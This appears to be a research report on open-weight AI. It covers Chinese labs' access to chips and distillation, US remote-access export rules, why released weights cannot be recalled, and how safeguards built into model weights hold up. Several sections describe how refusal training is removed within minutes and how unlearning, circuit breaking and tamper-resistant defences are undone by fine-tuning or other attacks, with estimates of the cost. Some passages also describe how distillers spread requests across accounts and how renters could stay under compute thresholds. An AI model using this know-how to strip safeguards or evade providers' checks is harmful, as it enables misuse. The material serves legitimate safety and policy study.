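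Feng noted that Moonshot had not disclosed which chips it used for training when it published the weights. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at an American think tank, repeated the Thailand claim in November without the word "likely", citing the White House. ChinaTalk mentions more independent evidence, an analysis by former OpenAI employee Will DePue that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips. This makes Kratsios's claim more plausible but doesn't show where Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

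Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, which addresses policy more than what happened in Thailand. Moonshot denied that distillation explained its model's performance, telling the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, the way its calculations fit together.

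Two American specialists also doubted that distillation was the main explanation. Uren quoted Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as writing that Kimi K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thought that the effect of distillation was overstated and that changes in training methods were making it less important. Ball's view carries some weight because blaming distillation would have suited OpenAI, which has accused people associated with Moonshot of extracting protected reasoning from its models.

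Ball's and Lambert's arguments are both compatible with Moonshot having distilled American models. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that Moonshot or people connected with it tried to. The two companies compete with Moonshot, but they also have the records of who used their models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters in November that getting training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder, and that this had slowed the company down. If that is true, distillation had been helping. Most likely, Moonshot did its own pretraining on a large supply of advanced chips, made real design improvements, and used American models' answers to speed up the later stages of training. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

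### How providers block distillation

A provider can interfere with distillation by looking for groups of accounts that send large numbers of similar prompts, closing those accounts, and withholding the model's reasoning. Anthropic has described its measures for detecting and blocking distillation, and OpenAI has reported disrupting attempts. Distillation is hard to detect because one request from a distiller can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer. The pattern only shows across many requests, which a distiller can spread over many accounts.

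Efforts to block distillation have had some effect. Z.ai delayed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November 2026, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases had made them attractive. So even if Anthropic and OpenAI protect their own models, developers can still distill a comparable model from a company that is less careful.

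Anyone who can run a strong open-weight model can distil it on their own machines, where no provider sees the requests and the model's full output probabilities are available. Published weights cannot be recalled, so later developers can also use each released model as a teacher.

### The November 2026 chip rule

On 19 November 2026, the United States closed much of the rental route through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that applies at once while the agency collects comments. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes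 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by failing to ask.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, worth roughly $19 million.

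That is little computing power for training a leading model. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would take about four years to do the same work. But they are more than enough to fine-tune many published models, so the rule restricts training new models much more than modifying existing ones.

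A data centre that bought its chips for other customers must get a licence itself if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The licence requirement still applies if the deal goes through a go-between or if another company trains the model on a Chinese firm's behalf. Data centres that were already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS will decide case by case.

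The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have put export controls on certain model weights but which the government never enforced.

The rule still has several gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts systems that only rank or recommend content, such as those behind a shopping site or a video feed. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a video company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. A data centre could claim that its chips recommend videos when they are training a language model, and BIS would need a way to check. Chinese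 companies are also exploring rentals in Europe and the United States through local firms with no obvious ties to China, according to the Hindustan Times article on Nvidia chips.

BIS's authority is uncertain too. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. The bill has not become law, which leaves the rule open to challenge. BIS has to enforce the rule, but its announcement described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

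Even so, the first effects appeared within days. Reuters, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre. The company is especially exposed because it rents its training computers and prefers overseas providers. It usually puts out a major release every six months (Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026), but expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One person familiar with its operations thought Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. The restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which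 has 750 billion weights and, the company says, performs like a model three or four times as large.

These delays come from unnamed sources and are mostly forecasts. ChinaTalk's model also predicts that, by the end of 2028, each tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay growth in the country's total computing for frontier training by a little over a month. At that rate, the rule would have to stop roughly half of the rented supply to cause the six-month delay in the article's headline. The delay in what AI models can do may be shorter than this delay in computing, because Chinese developers can learn from American models and published research.

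Chinese chips could eventually make the rule much less important. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend processors, according to people familiar with the matter. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. The American restrictions give Chinese companies a stronger reason to make those systems work by cutting off the alternatives.

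### Training on scattered machines

A developer that can't get one large cluster might try to combine many small ones. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different portions of the data and average their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one full set of corrections is 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than 12 hours, and training needs many thousands of steps. Decentralised methods reduce the traffic by letting each site take hundreds of steps on its own before sharing anything, and by compressing what each site sends.

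Memory is a second obstacle. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores corrections and running averages alongside each one. A full copy of a model with 2.8 trillion weights would need about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of 560 H100s. Splitting one copy among people with a single chip each would bring back the heavy network traffic that decentralised methods are meant to avoid.

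In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers described it as the largest decentralised pretraining run yet. Participants joined and left freely over the internet, training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 has 39 times as many weights. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the Covenant-72B run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which one cluster at the American threshold could do in less than three weeks.

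Decentralised training also needs at least as many chips in total as ordinary training, so a developer still has to obtain them, but they can be spread across several sites. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of several companies, staying below the threshold at every site, and join them through its own training software. The American rule counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. BIS would first have to discover that the separately owned sites had the same customer, then decide whether sites running a single training job meet that description.

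## How copies spread and why withdrawal fails

Once a developer uploads a model's weights, copies spread through websites, file-sharing networks and hosting companies that the developer doesn't control. Any of them can keep supplying the model after the developer deletes the original page.

### From one upload to many copies

Most copies start at Hugging Face, which has been the leading site since 2019 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025). A model's page there holds the weights, usually split across many files, and a short configuration file that describes the model's design. People usually download these files through a program, which requests the model by name and stores the files on the user's machine for later use.

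Developers often publish the same files in several places. Alibaba puts its Qwen models on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, its own platform, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Mirror sites, which automatically copy another site's contents, add more sources.

File-sharing networks need no central website. With BitTorrent, a publisher divides a model file into small pieces and posts a torrent, a tiny file containing a digital fingerprint of each piece. Everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on, and the fingerprints let strangers check that what they receive is genuine. The publisher can then disconnect, and the model stays available as long as the people still online hold all the pieces between them. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model this way. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that BitTorrent's designers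 wanted to prevent any one party from controlling it.

Volunteers soon add compressed versions. Many use GGUF, a file format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a Hugging Face page by ubergarm, offers a compressed build of a Moonshot model with instructions for starting it. Once llama.cpp is installed, one command downloads and runs the model. The original developer does very little of this work. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the Qwen team published only 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report Hugging Face released in August.

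Derivatives have derivatives of their own. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed versions of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google. Someone who builds on Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model doesn't need Alibaba's page.

Many derivatives are also made outside the original model's country. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3% of them were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. Developers don't always publicize the connection. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, but people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are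 Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports. Rakuten's model would still work if DeepSeek withdrew V3.

The remaining channel is cloud companies that download the weights once, load them onto their own chips and sell access to customers who never handle the file. For these customers, an open-weight model works much like a closed one, except that several companies may offer it and its developer may have no contract with any of them.

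### What the counts measure

Published figures for Qwen, the most copied family of open models, differ by a factor of three because they measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own totals in August. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of the derivatives on its site, and CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Hugging Face's count of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers only about 1,500 leading language models and filters out suspicious spikes in the older data.

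| What the figure counts | Period | Qwen total |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from all platforms, according to Alibaba | Six months to August 2026 (Fortune) or all time (CCPIT) | More than 3 billion |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | 2026, to August | About 2.045 billion |
| Downloads of the language models that Lambert and Brand track | November 2023 to March 2026 | 942 million |
| Derivatives, according to Alibaba | All time, to August 2026 | More than 300,000 |
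| Derivatives on Hugging Face | All time, to August 2026 | 151,448 |

Other developers are far behind. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026. Qwen gained 180 to 210 new derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

Hugging Face counts any request to the servers that hold the model files as a download, so these figures don't measure how many people have a model or how many lasting copies exist. Software companies often test their programs automatically, and each test may fetch the same small model again. One small model, which turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 "likes" from users.

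Download counts miss other copies. A company can download a model once and install it on thousands of its own machines. Cloud companies also store copies, and Hugging Face can't see what people share through ModelScope or BitTorrent. Lambert and Brand still think the broad trends are sound because other usage data they examined moved in the same direction.

Yet downloads can be a poor guide to how much people use a particular model. Lambert and Brand also added up the text that the ten most used open models processed each month on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though its Llama models may have had some use outside the top ten. People had downloaded Llama models 476 million times by March 2026. DeepSeek had the largest share on OpenRouter, at 31.1%, with far fewer downloads than Qwen.

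Derivative counts depend on labels that uploaders add themselves. Early in 2026, Hugging Face found more than 113,000 models built on Qwen but more than 200,000 with a Qwen tag. Lambert and Brand leave out compressed copies and anything with five downloads or fewer. A count meant to assess recall should include both, because a compressed copy is a working model even if only one person has it. But some derivatives are only LoRA adapters, the small sets of added numbers that fine-tuning can produce. Adapters don't preserve the model, because they are useless without the original weights.

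About 86% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of model pages account for 99.2% of all downloads. Removing a popular page can therefore affect many downloads, but any of the obscure pages may hold a complete copy of the same model.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its large language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. The full model was on BitTorrent within days, according to a letter from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (US Senate, 2023). Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* traced the torrent to a user of the message board 4chan, where others said they were already running the model on their own machines. Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

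Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a website for sharing code, to remove llama-dl, a tool for downloading LLaMA. The notice was dated 20 March, at least two weeks after the torrent appeared. Other users had copied the llama-dl page. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of these copies and believed that most or all of the copies infringed Meta's copyright, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 pages.

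Meta also sent Hugging Face a takedown request. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, told the owner of a LLaMA page about the request and asked both sides to discuss it in public. The post linked to a discussion on another LLaMA page, but the link was dead when one reader tried it.

These requests made the model harder to find on two popular websites, but they couldn't delete it from anyone's computer or stop people sharing it over BitTorrent. When the senators wrote to Meta on 6 June, 11 weeks after the GitHub notice, they still described LLaMA's availability as unrestrained. Fortune (2023) reported in March that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

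Even on a cooperative website, a copyright takedown may not last. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who thinks a removal was a mistake can contest it. GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner starts legal action. Meta would also have had to persuade a court that copyright covers model weights, which is unsettled because software sets the weights automatically.

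Meta could argue that nobody had permission to redistribute LLaMA. A developer that publishes under a permissive licence cannot make that argument. Alibaba releases many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a software licence that irrevocably allows anyone to copy and share the files. Meta apparently still enforces the stricter licence on its later Llama models. Techyon reports that the Heretic Free Software Project removed Llama derivatives from the pages it controls after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf.

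### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, users had saved the weights. They reposted the model on Hugging Face and made compressed versions, and hosting companies offered the largest version to paying customers.

WizardLM-2 shows how quickly copying can make a withdrawal fail, but it doesn't show whether a determined recall would work. Microsoft had skipped a check and hadn't announced any dangerous ability, so it had little reason to pursue the copies. It had also released the model under the Apache licence, which allowed people to repost it.

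Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, was available for much longer. Runway, an American company, published it on Hugging Face in October 2022 and removed the page in August 2024 without giving a public reason. By then, many other programs used the model. Longpre and colleagues list it among the most downloaded models in Hugging Face's history. Programs that downloaded it from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address, but users soon posted the same files on a new page.

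The many altered versions also stayed in use. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

In all three cases, the model stayed available after the developer or a website removed something, despite Microsoft's prompt action and the legal threats over LLaMA. These are only three cases, and none involved a model so dangerous that governments and websites in many countries worked together to remove it.

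### The odds of deleting every copy

A much better-organised effort would still face bad odds. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy, and investigators find and delete each one with a probability of 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that every copy is gone is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. To have an even chance of deleting them all, investigators would need to succeed with each copy 99.93% of the time.

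A popular model probably has far more than 1,000 copies. Even if only one in a thousand of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads left a separate, lasting copy, a single month would add 3,000 copies.

In practice, the outcomes wouldn't be independent. If one cloud company held 900 of the 1,000 copies and deleted them all on request, investigators would have only 100 others to find. Their chance of finding all of those would be 0.37, which is a large improvement but still less than even. However, people who kept a copy because they expected a recall would be harder to find than average, which would lower the chance.

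Copying continues during the search. Suppose investigators find every copy, but each holder has passed on an average of 1.1 new copies by then. Ten copies would become more than 100 after 25 rounds of copying and removal. If the average were 0.9, the copies would eventually disappear. Withdrawal can lower the average by making a model harder to find and share, so it may reduce the number of copies even when it can't eliminate them. But a single popular torrent can produce thousands of copies.

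Deletion is most plausible soon after a theft, before the thief has shared the file. With ten copies, the same 99% success rate would give a 90% chance of removing them all. Investigators would still have to know that the theft had happened and who had the copies. The break-ins at Fireworks AI in October 2026 show that a developer's own security isn't enough. A company that runs models for other businesses also holds the models' weights, so every host a developer uses gives thieves another place to steal them from.

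### How size limits use

Large models are awkward to copy and expensive to run. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Loading them takes 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. At about $25,000 per chip, 18 chips cost $450,000. Servers usually contain eight such chips, so in practice a user would probably need three servers, with 24 chips in total.

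Storing the weights is far easier than running them. The whole compressed file fits on one large hard disk and downloads in a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. A thief with the same connection could copy it just as quickly. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take about 13 days, giving its security staff more time to notice.

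Download figures suggest that size limits direct use. Models with more than 100 billion weights account for 1% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, while those with fewer than one billion account for 83%. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads.

Commercial hosts weaken this limit, because a customer can pay for each request instead of buying 18 chips. In one week of October 2026, OpenRouter's customers used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 to process 33.6 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. That was 18% of the service's total and nine times as much as the week before. An update came out two days before that week began. A large model can therefore reach a huge number of users within days, although very few of them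 could run it themselves.

But hosting also restores some control, because a host can block customers or stop offering a model. According to NTIA, large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so a model's size affects how well takedown requests can control it. The developer still depends on hosts to cooperate. If one host drops the model, another that has saved the weights can take over its customers.

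Smaller copies reduce the need for expensive hardware. Storing Kimi K3 at two bits per weight would halve its size to 0.7 terabytes, so it would fit on nine chips, but with some loss of accuracy. By the middle of August, less than three weeks after Moonshot published the weights, llama.cpp users had compressed builds of models as large as K3. llama.cpp can also keep part of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than an AI chip's memory but much slower. That speed might be tolerable for someone who can wait overnight for a few answers, but not for running a team of agents.

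Distillation can reduce the size much further by giving a small model part of a larger one's skill at a particular task, though the small model will usually be worse at unfamiliar or difficult tasks. A model with eight billion weights takes up only four gigabytes at four bits per weight and runs on many laptops. Developers are also getting more capability from each weight, so the hardware needed for a given dangerous ability is likely to shrink over time. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which the company says rivals much larger models, would fit on five chips at four bits per weight, compared with 18 for Kimi K3.

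### Where withdrawal still has some effect

Withdrawing a model works best against people who aren't trying hard to get it. NTIA cites GitHub's observation that material posted publicly on the internet is obscure by default, and that people mostly find it through large platforms. If Hugging Face removes a model, the site's search page stops recommending it, and programs that request the model by name stop working. Some users will look for another copy, but others will switch to a different model.

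A withdrawal has more effect if the platform also removes reposts and altered versions. Hugging Face can delete pages that belong to other accounts, which a developer usually can't do. Identical reposts are easy to find because their files have the same digital fingerprint as the original. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the platform needs other ways to recognise altered versions. Adapters that rely on the original model would also become less useful if all the popular copies disappeared.

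For the largest models, hosting companies are probably the most useful place to act. Few people can buy two dozen advanced chips, so if the main hosts all dropped a model, most of its users would lose it at once. But well-resourced groups, which governments may worry about most, would keep it. Getting hosts to drop a model that runs on a laptop would achieve much less.

A developer can also publish a better version and let people move to it. Llama dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten without Meta withdrawing anything. But people can keep using an old model for years if it does its job well enough. Of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. A criminal who has stripped the safeguards from an old model would have even less reason to switch, unless the replacement were more capable and just as easy to misuse.

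## Safeguards built into published weights

Copies of a published model stay in use, so the only lasting protection against misuse is whatever the developer has built into the weights. Monitoring and account bans, which limit misuse of a hosted model, stop working once the model is published because users no longer send their requests to the developer.

The developer can publish the model with a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable it. The model runs just as well without it. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in published filters because they can prevent accidents and stop unskilled users, and other developers can build them into their own products.

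### Why refusals are shallow

Most developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, by fine-tuning it on examples that pair such requests with refusals. By then the model has learned chemistry, biology and programming from trillions of tokens of text, and a small amount of refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" around the underlying abilities. A little more fine-tuning can undo the refusal training, even by accident when someone fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.

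In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety research group, reported that free software could remove the refusals from leading open models in less than ten minutes. Altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma answered dangerous requests that the originals had refused. The creator of one such program said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total.

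Researchers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, or to make it harder to recover. They test these safeguards by acting as attackers and training the protected model on text about the forbidden subject, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. They measure how much training restores the ability, in either tokens of text or steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text.

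### Removing knowledge after training

"Unlearning" methods try to make a finished model forget a subject. One of the most common, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses further training to change the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The training pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text is dangerous, which leaves little usable information for later parts of the calculation, and keeps them close to their original values when the text is harmless. Circuit breaking, a related method, adds LoRA adapters that turn the model's internal response to dangerous text at right angles to the original response.

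These methods look effective until someone attacks them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models on text with the most heavily medical documents removed. In the largest model, adding RMU raised the error on medical questions more than any other method compared. But fine-tuning on 150,000 tokens of medical text was enough to undo the protection, compared with 100,000 for the same model without RMU. The error fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, which suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the model's medical knowledge rather than removed it.

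Circuit breaking can fail even when nobody is trying to remove it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguard soon stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with the biology the safeguard was meant to suppress. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could remove the protection without knowing it.

### Training against tampering

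Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the safeguard harder to remove. The developer simulates an attack during training, for example by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on dangerous text, then adjusts the original weights so the same attack would make less progress. The developer repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its useful abilities.

Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best ones have lasted only several hundred training steps against outside testers, and many others have failed within dozens. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, while a real attacker can choose different examples or a different training speed.

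An attacker can also get harmful output without fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested models with two safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. With the safeguards alone, fewer than 10% of attempts to get harmful output succeeded, but two kinds of attack that require no fine-tuning raised this to between 16% and 97%. A new defence, ART, simulates one of those attacks during training and lowered the success rate in every setting, but no defence brought it back down to its original level, and the dangerous knowledge remained in the weights.

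Models that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose some general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and required a lot of compute, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged unrelated abilities and still resisted fine-tuning poorly.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

A developer can filter knowledge out of the training data so that it doesn't have to be removed from the model later. Tse and colleagues rank this filtering among the most durable defences available. The UK AI Security Institute considers it one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with an audit by testers who have full access to the weights.

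*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of filtering training data to guard against biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full text and others on filtered versions. The filter began with a list of key terms that another language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. Software kept the training documents with few or no matches to the list, which were more than 90% of the total. A classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, could then check the rest and restore harmless ones.

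The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, and many were harmless.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options, so the researchers picked out 868 questions that at least one of three other models failed to guess from the options alone. They also used a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about the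 level of chance on the harder version, with no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had broken the circuit-breaking safeguard, did not restore the missing knowledge.

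Even this is a modest financial barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $136. A determined group could afford to train for far longer. The group would also need suitable text to train on, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the training data, to misinform the models as well as withhold knowledge from them. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

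Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which again used medicine as the stand-in. A classifier labels each token as medical or not. The training software then replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict them. An article about farming can stay in the collection after losing its one sentence on food poisoning. Small fragments matter because models can learn from them. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from occasional phrases in its English training documents.

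Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse in biology, but its scores in other subjects were unaffected. Undoing the token filtering took 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning method RMU.

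When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. This result counters the objection that a model may have to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

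Some developers of biological models, which work with genes or proteins instead of words, already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2's data leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open's data leave out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the developers adopted this safeguard before anyone had tested how well it resists fine-tuning in such models.

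### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering doesn't give the model any signal about the forbidden subject. Glarou and Jaggi added one by using some of the removed documents to train the model against medicine. They first took out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of these for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the medical text. Leaving out some details of the training software, the two kinds of step are

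ordinary: θ ← θ − η∇L(retained text)

suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the penalty for predicting the next token badly, and ∇L for the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. The step size is η, and c makes the suppression steps larger. It was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest. An ordinary step makes the model better at predicting the text, and a suppression step makes it worse.

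The table gives the number of medical fine-tuning tokens each model needed before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
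| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Prediction of general text hardly changed. Compared with an unfiltered model, suppression raised the error by 0.59 on biology questions and 4.09 on medical questions, while filtering alone raised it by 0.44 and 1.27.

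The protection is still weak in absolute terms. 2.09 million tokens is about 260 research papers, assuming 8,000 tokens per paper, and only 0.01% of the text Glarou and Jaggi originally used to train the model.

Although these numbers look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, they don't show which method is stronger, because the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical articles well, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer hard questions about a subject. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject's articles before it can answer such questions. The experiments also used different models, subjects and filters.

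More encouragingly, the attack needed to undo suppression grew more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the attack needed to undo document filtering became slightly shorter. But Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and nobody has shown that this trend continues that far or applies to a dangerous subject.

One variant of the method shows that a test without an attack can be very misleading. Training software keeps running averages of its recent corrections, and in this variant ordinary training and suppression shared the same averages. The resulting models seemed to know far less about medicine, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The variant also did much more damage to the models' knowledge of biology. Few developers test their models with fine-tuning attacks before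 release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. The model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot offered it through its apps and API on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

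During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the training software rewards the model's successful attempts. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

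It then compared versions with and without the removals on an internal test. Each task gave the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint. The targets included the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code the model had chosen, with the program's usual defences switched on. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81.0%.

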